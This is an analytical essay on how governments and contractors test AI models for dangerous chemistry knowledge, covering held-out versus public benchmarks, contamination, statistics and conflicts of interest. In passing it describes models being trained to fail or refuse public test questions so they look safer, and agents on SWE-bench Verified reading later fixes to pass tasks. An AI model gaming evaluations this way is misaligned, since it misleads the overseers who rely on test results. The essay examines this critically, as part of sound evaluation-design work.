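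Models often identified a question as potentially dual-use and then gave a substantive answer anyway. This is not necessarily a fault, because every question could come from an honest chemist, and a model that refused them all would be useless in a laboratory. The researchers had also expected models to refuse more often when the risk was high and the benefit low. Sehwag told FedScoop that they found no such relationship, which is a more worrying result.

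The models' ratings of how serious the risk was also agreed only weakly with the experts' ratings. This is hard to interpret because the announcement does not report how well the experts agreed with one another. If two chemists often disagree, no model could agree closely with both.

Developers also use public tests of dangerous chemistry. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (November 2026) relies on WMDP-Chem, which has 408 multiple-choice questions with four options each. Anyone can inspect the questions, and at least two experts from different organisations checked them. But public questions carry two risks that held-out questions guard against. A developer could train a model to fail or refuse the public questions, which would make it look safer than it is. A model could also memorise the answers through ordinary contamination, which would make it look more dangerous.

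### Testing a model that anyone can download

The US centre evaluated the Chinese model DeepSeek V4 Pro in April 2026, according to NIST. Held-out questions are easier to protect when testing an open-weight model like this one than a closed one. To test a closed model, testers usually have to send the questions to the developer's computers, where the developer could keep a copy. With an open-weight model, they can download the weights and run the test on their own machines, which keeps the questions private as long as they also block internet access.

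A government can use held-out questions to check whether a foreign model's public scores reflect real ability. In an invented example, a Chinese model gets 80% on a public test and 68% on a private one, while an American model gets 78% and 74%. The private questions may be harder, but that should affect both models. The Chinese model drops 12 points and the American one drops 4, so the extra 8 points may be due to contamination.

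With 200 questions in each test, though, the 95% range for that 8-point difference is roughly −4 to 20 points. With 1,000 in each, it is roughly 3 to 13. Even then, contamination is only one possible explanation, because the private questions may happen to cover subjects in which the American model is stronger.

Outsiders have particular reason to check such results because the centre's job includes promoting American interests, so it is not a neutral judge of Chinese models. Anyone with enough computing power can repeat a test of an open model, but only if the test is public.

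An assessment by someone with different interests is a partial substitute. In November 2026 Concordia AI's *DeepSeek V4 Pro 0813 Systemic Risk Assessment* (2026) examined a later version of the model. DeepSeek commissioned the assessment, so it might be biased in the company's favour rather than against it. If Concordia and the centre tested the same version for the same risk and reached the same result, that would be better evidence than either result alone.

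### Open and secret tests

Fenkell argues that governments need their own secret tests because models "overfit" to widely distributed ones, meaning they do well on those tests without a matching improvement elsewhere. The 2024 arithmetic results support him, at least for some models.

But outsiders have repeatedly found faults in public tests that the designers missed. Users of SWE-bench Verified discovered that agents could read later fixes in a project's history. The benchmark's organisers host records of the tests on its leaderboard, so others could later check how much this had affected the results. The centre learned from other evaluators' published transcripts that they ran the benchmark without internet access, which the centre had been allowing. If DualChem's answer key contains an error, only Scale, the government and their reviewers can find it.

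NIST does publish AITE's scoring formulas, so anyone can notice the strange weighting in the public safety test without seeing the frames.

CAISI suggests that evaluators could also publish data on a representative subset of tasks and hold back the rest. Suppose Scale released 60 of its 600 questions and kept the other 540 secret. If an outside chemist found no faults in the 60, she could be 95% confident that fewer than about 5% of all the questions were faulty, because with a fault rate of 5% the chance of 60 good questions in a row is 0.95⁶⁰, or just under 5%. The 60 have to be a random sample, since Scale could otherwise release its best questions. If some questions were too dangerous to publish, the chemist could examine them under a confidentiality agreement.

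A test's owner could also release all the questions after replacing them, much as TREC's old questions became practice material. This wouldn't help anyone who had to rely on the results in the meantime, but the owner would have more reason to check the questions carefully, knowing that outsiders would eventually read them.

### A test writer with two kinds of customer

Scale builds tests for companies as well as governments. In June 2025 Meta, which develops its own models, agreed to buy a 49% stake in it. Scale could favour an important customer, even unintentionally, by choosing questions that suit that customer's model. It could also use what it learns from writing a secret test when it produces training data to sell. There is no evidence that Scale has done either, but secrecy would make both hard to detect.

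The results could affect sales too. NIST has an agreement with the General Services Administration, which buys for the US government, to support evaluating AI systems during procurement. Sehwag suggests that independent assessments could help procurement teams.

Fenkell partly answers this. The government chose the subject, and he says it must analyse the results and make the policy decisions. He also says that Scale had the skill and capacity to build good tests, while the government understood the risks and could bring people together. That is a reasonable case for hiring a contractor, since few agencies employ enough chemists to write 600 such questions. But choosing chemistry does not determine which questions go into the test, and Scale ran the models and announced the findings itself. Scale also has an interest in further work. Fenkell told FedScoop that it could easily build similar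 tests in any field the government cares about.

Concordia faced a more direct conflict of interest, because DeepSeek, the model's developer, was paying for the test. Concordia states that DeepSeek agreed in advance to a fee that did not depend on the outcome, and did not review, revise or veto the findings. Scale's announcement contains no similar statement about its customers. Scale could say which developers it works for, and separate the staff who write government tests from those who prepare training data.

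The centre could also run the next test itself and publish the results, while Scale only writes the questions. The centre would still have to trust the writers not to reuse them.
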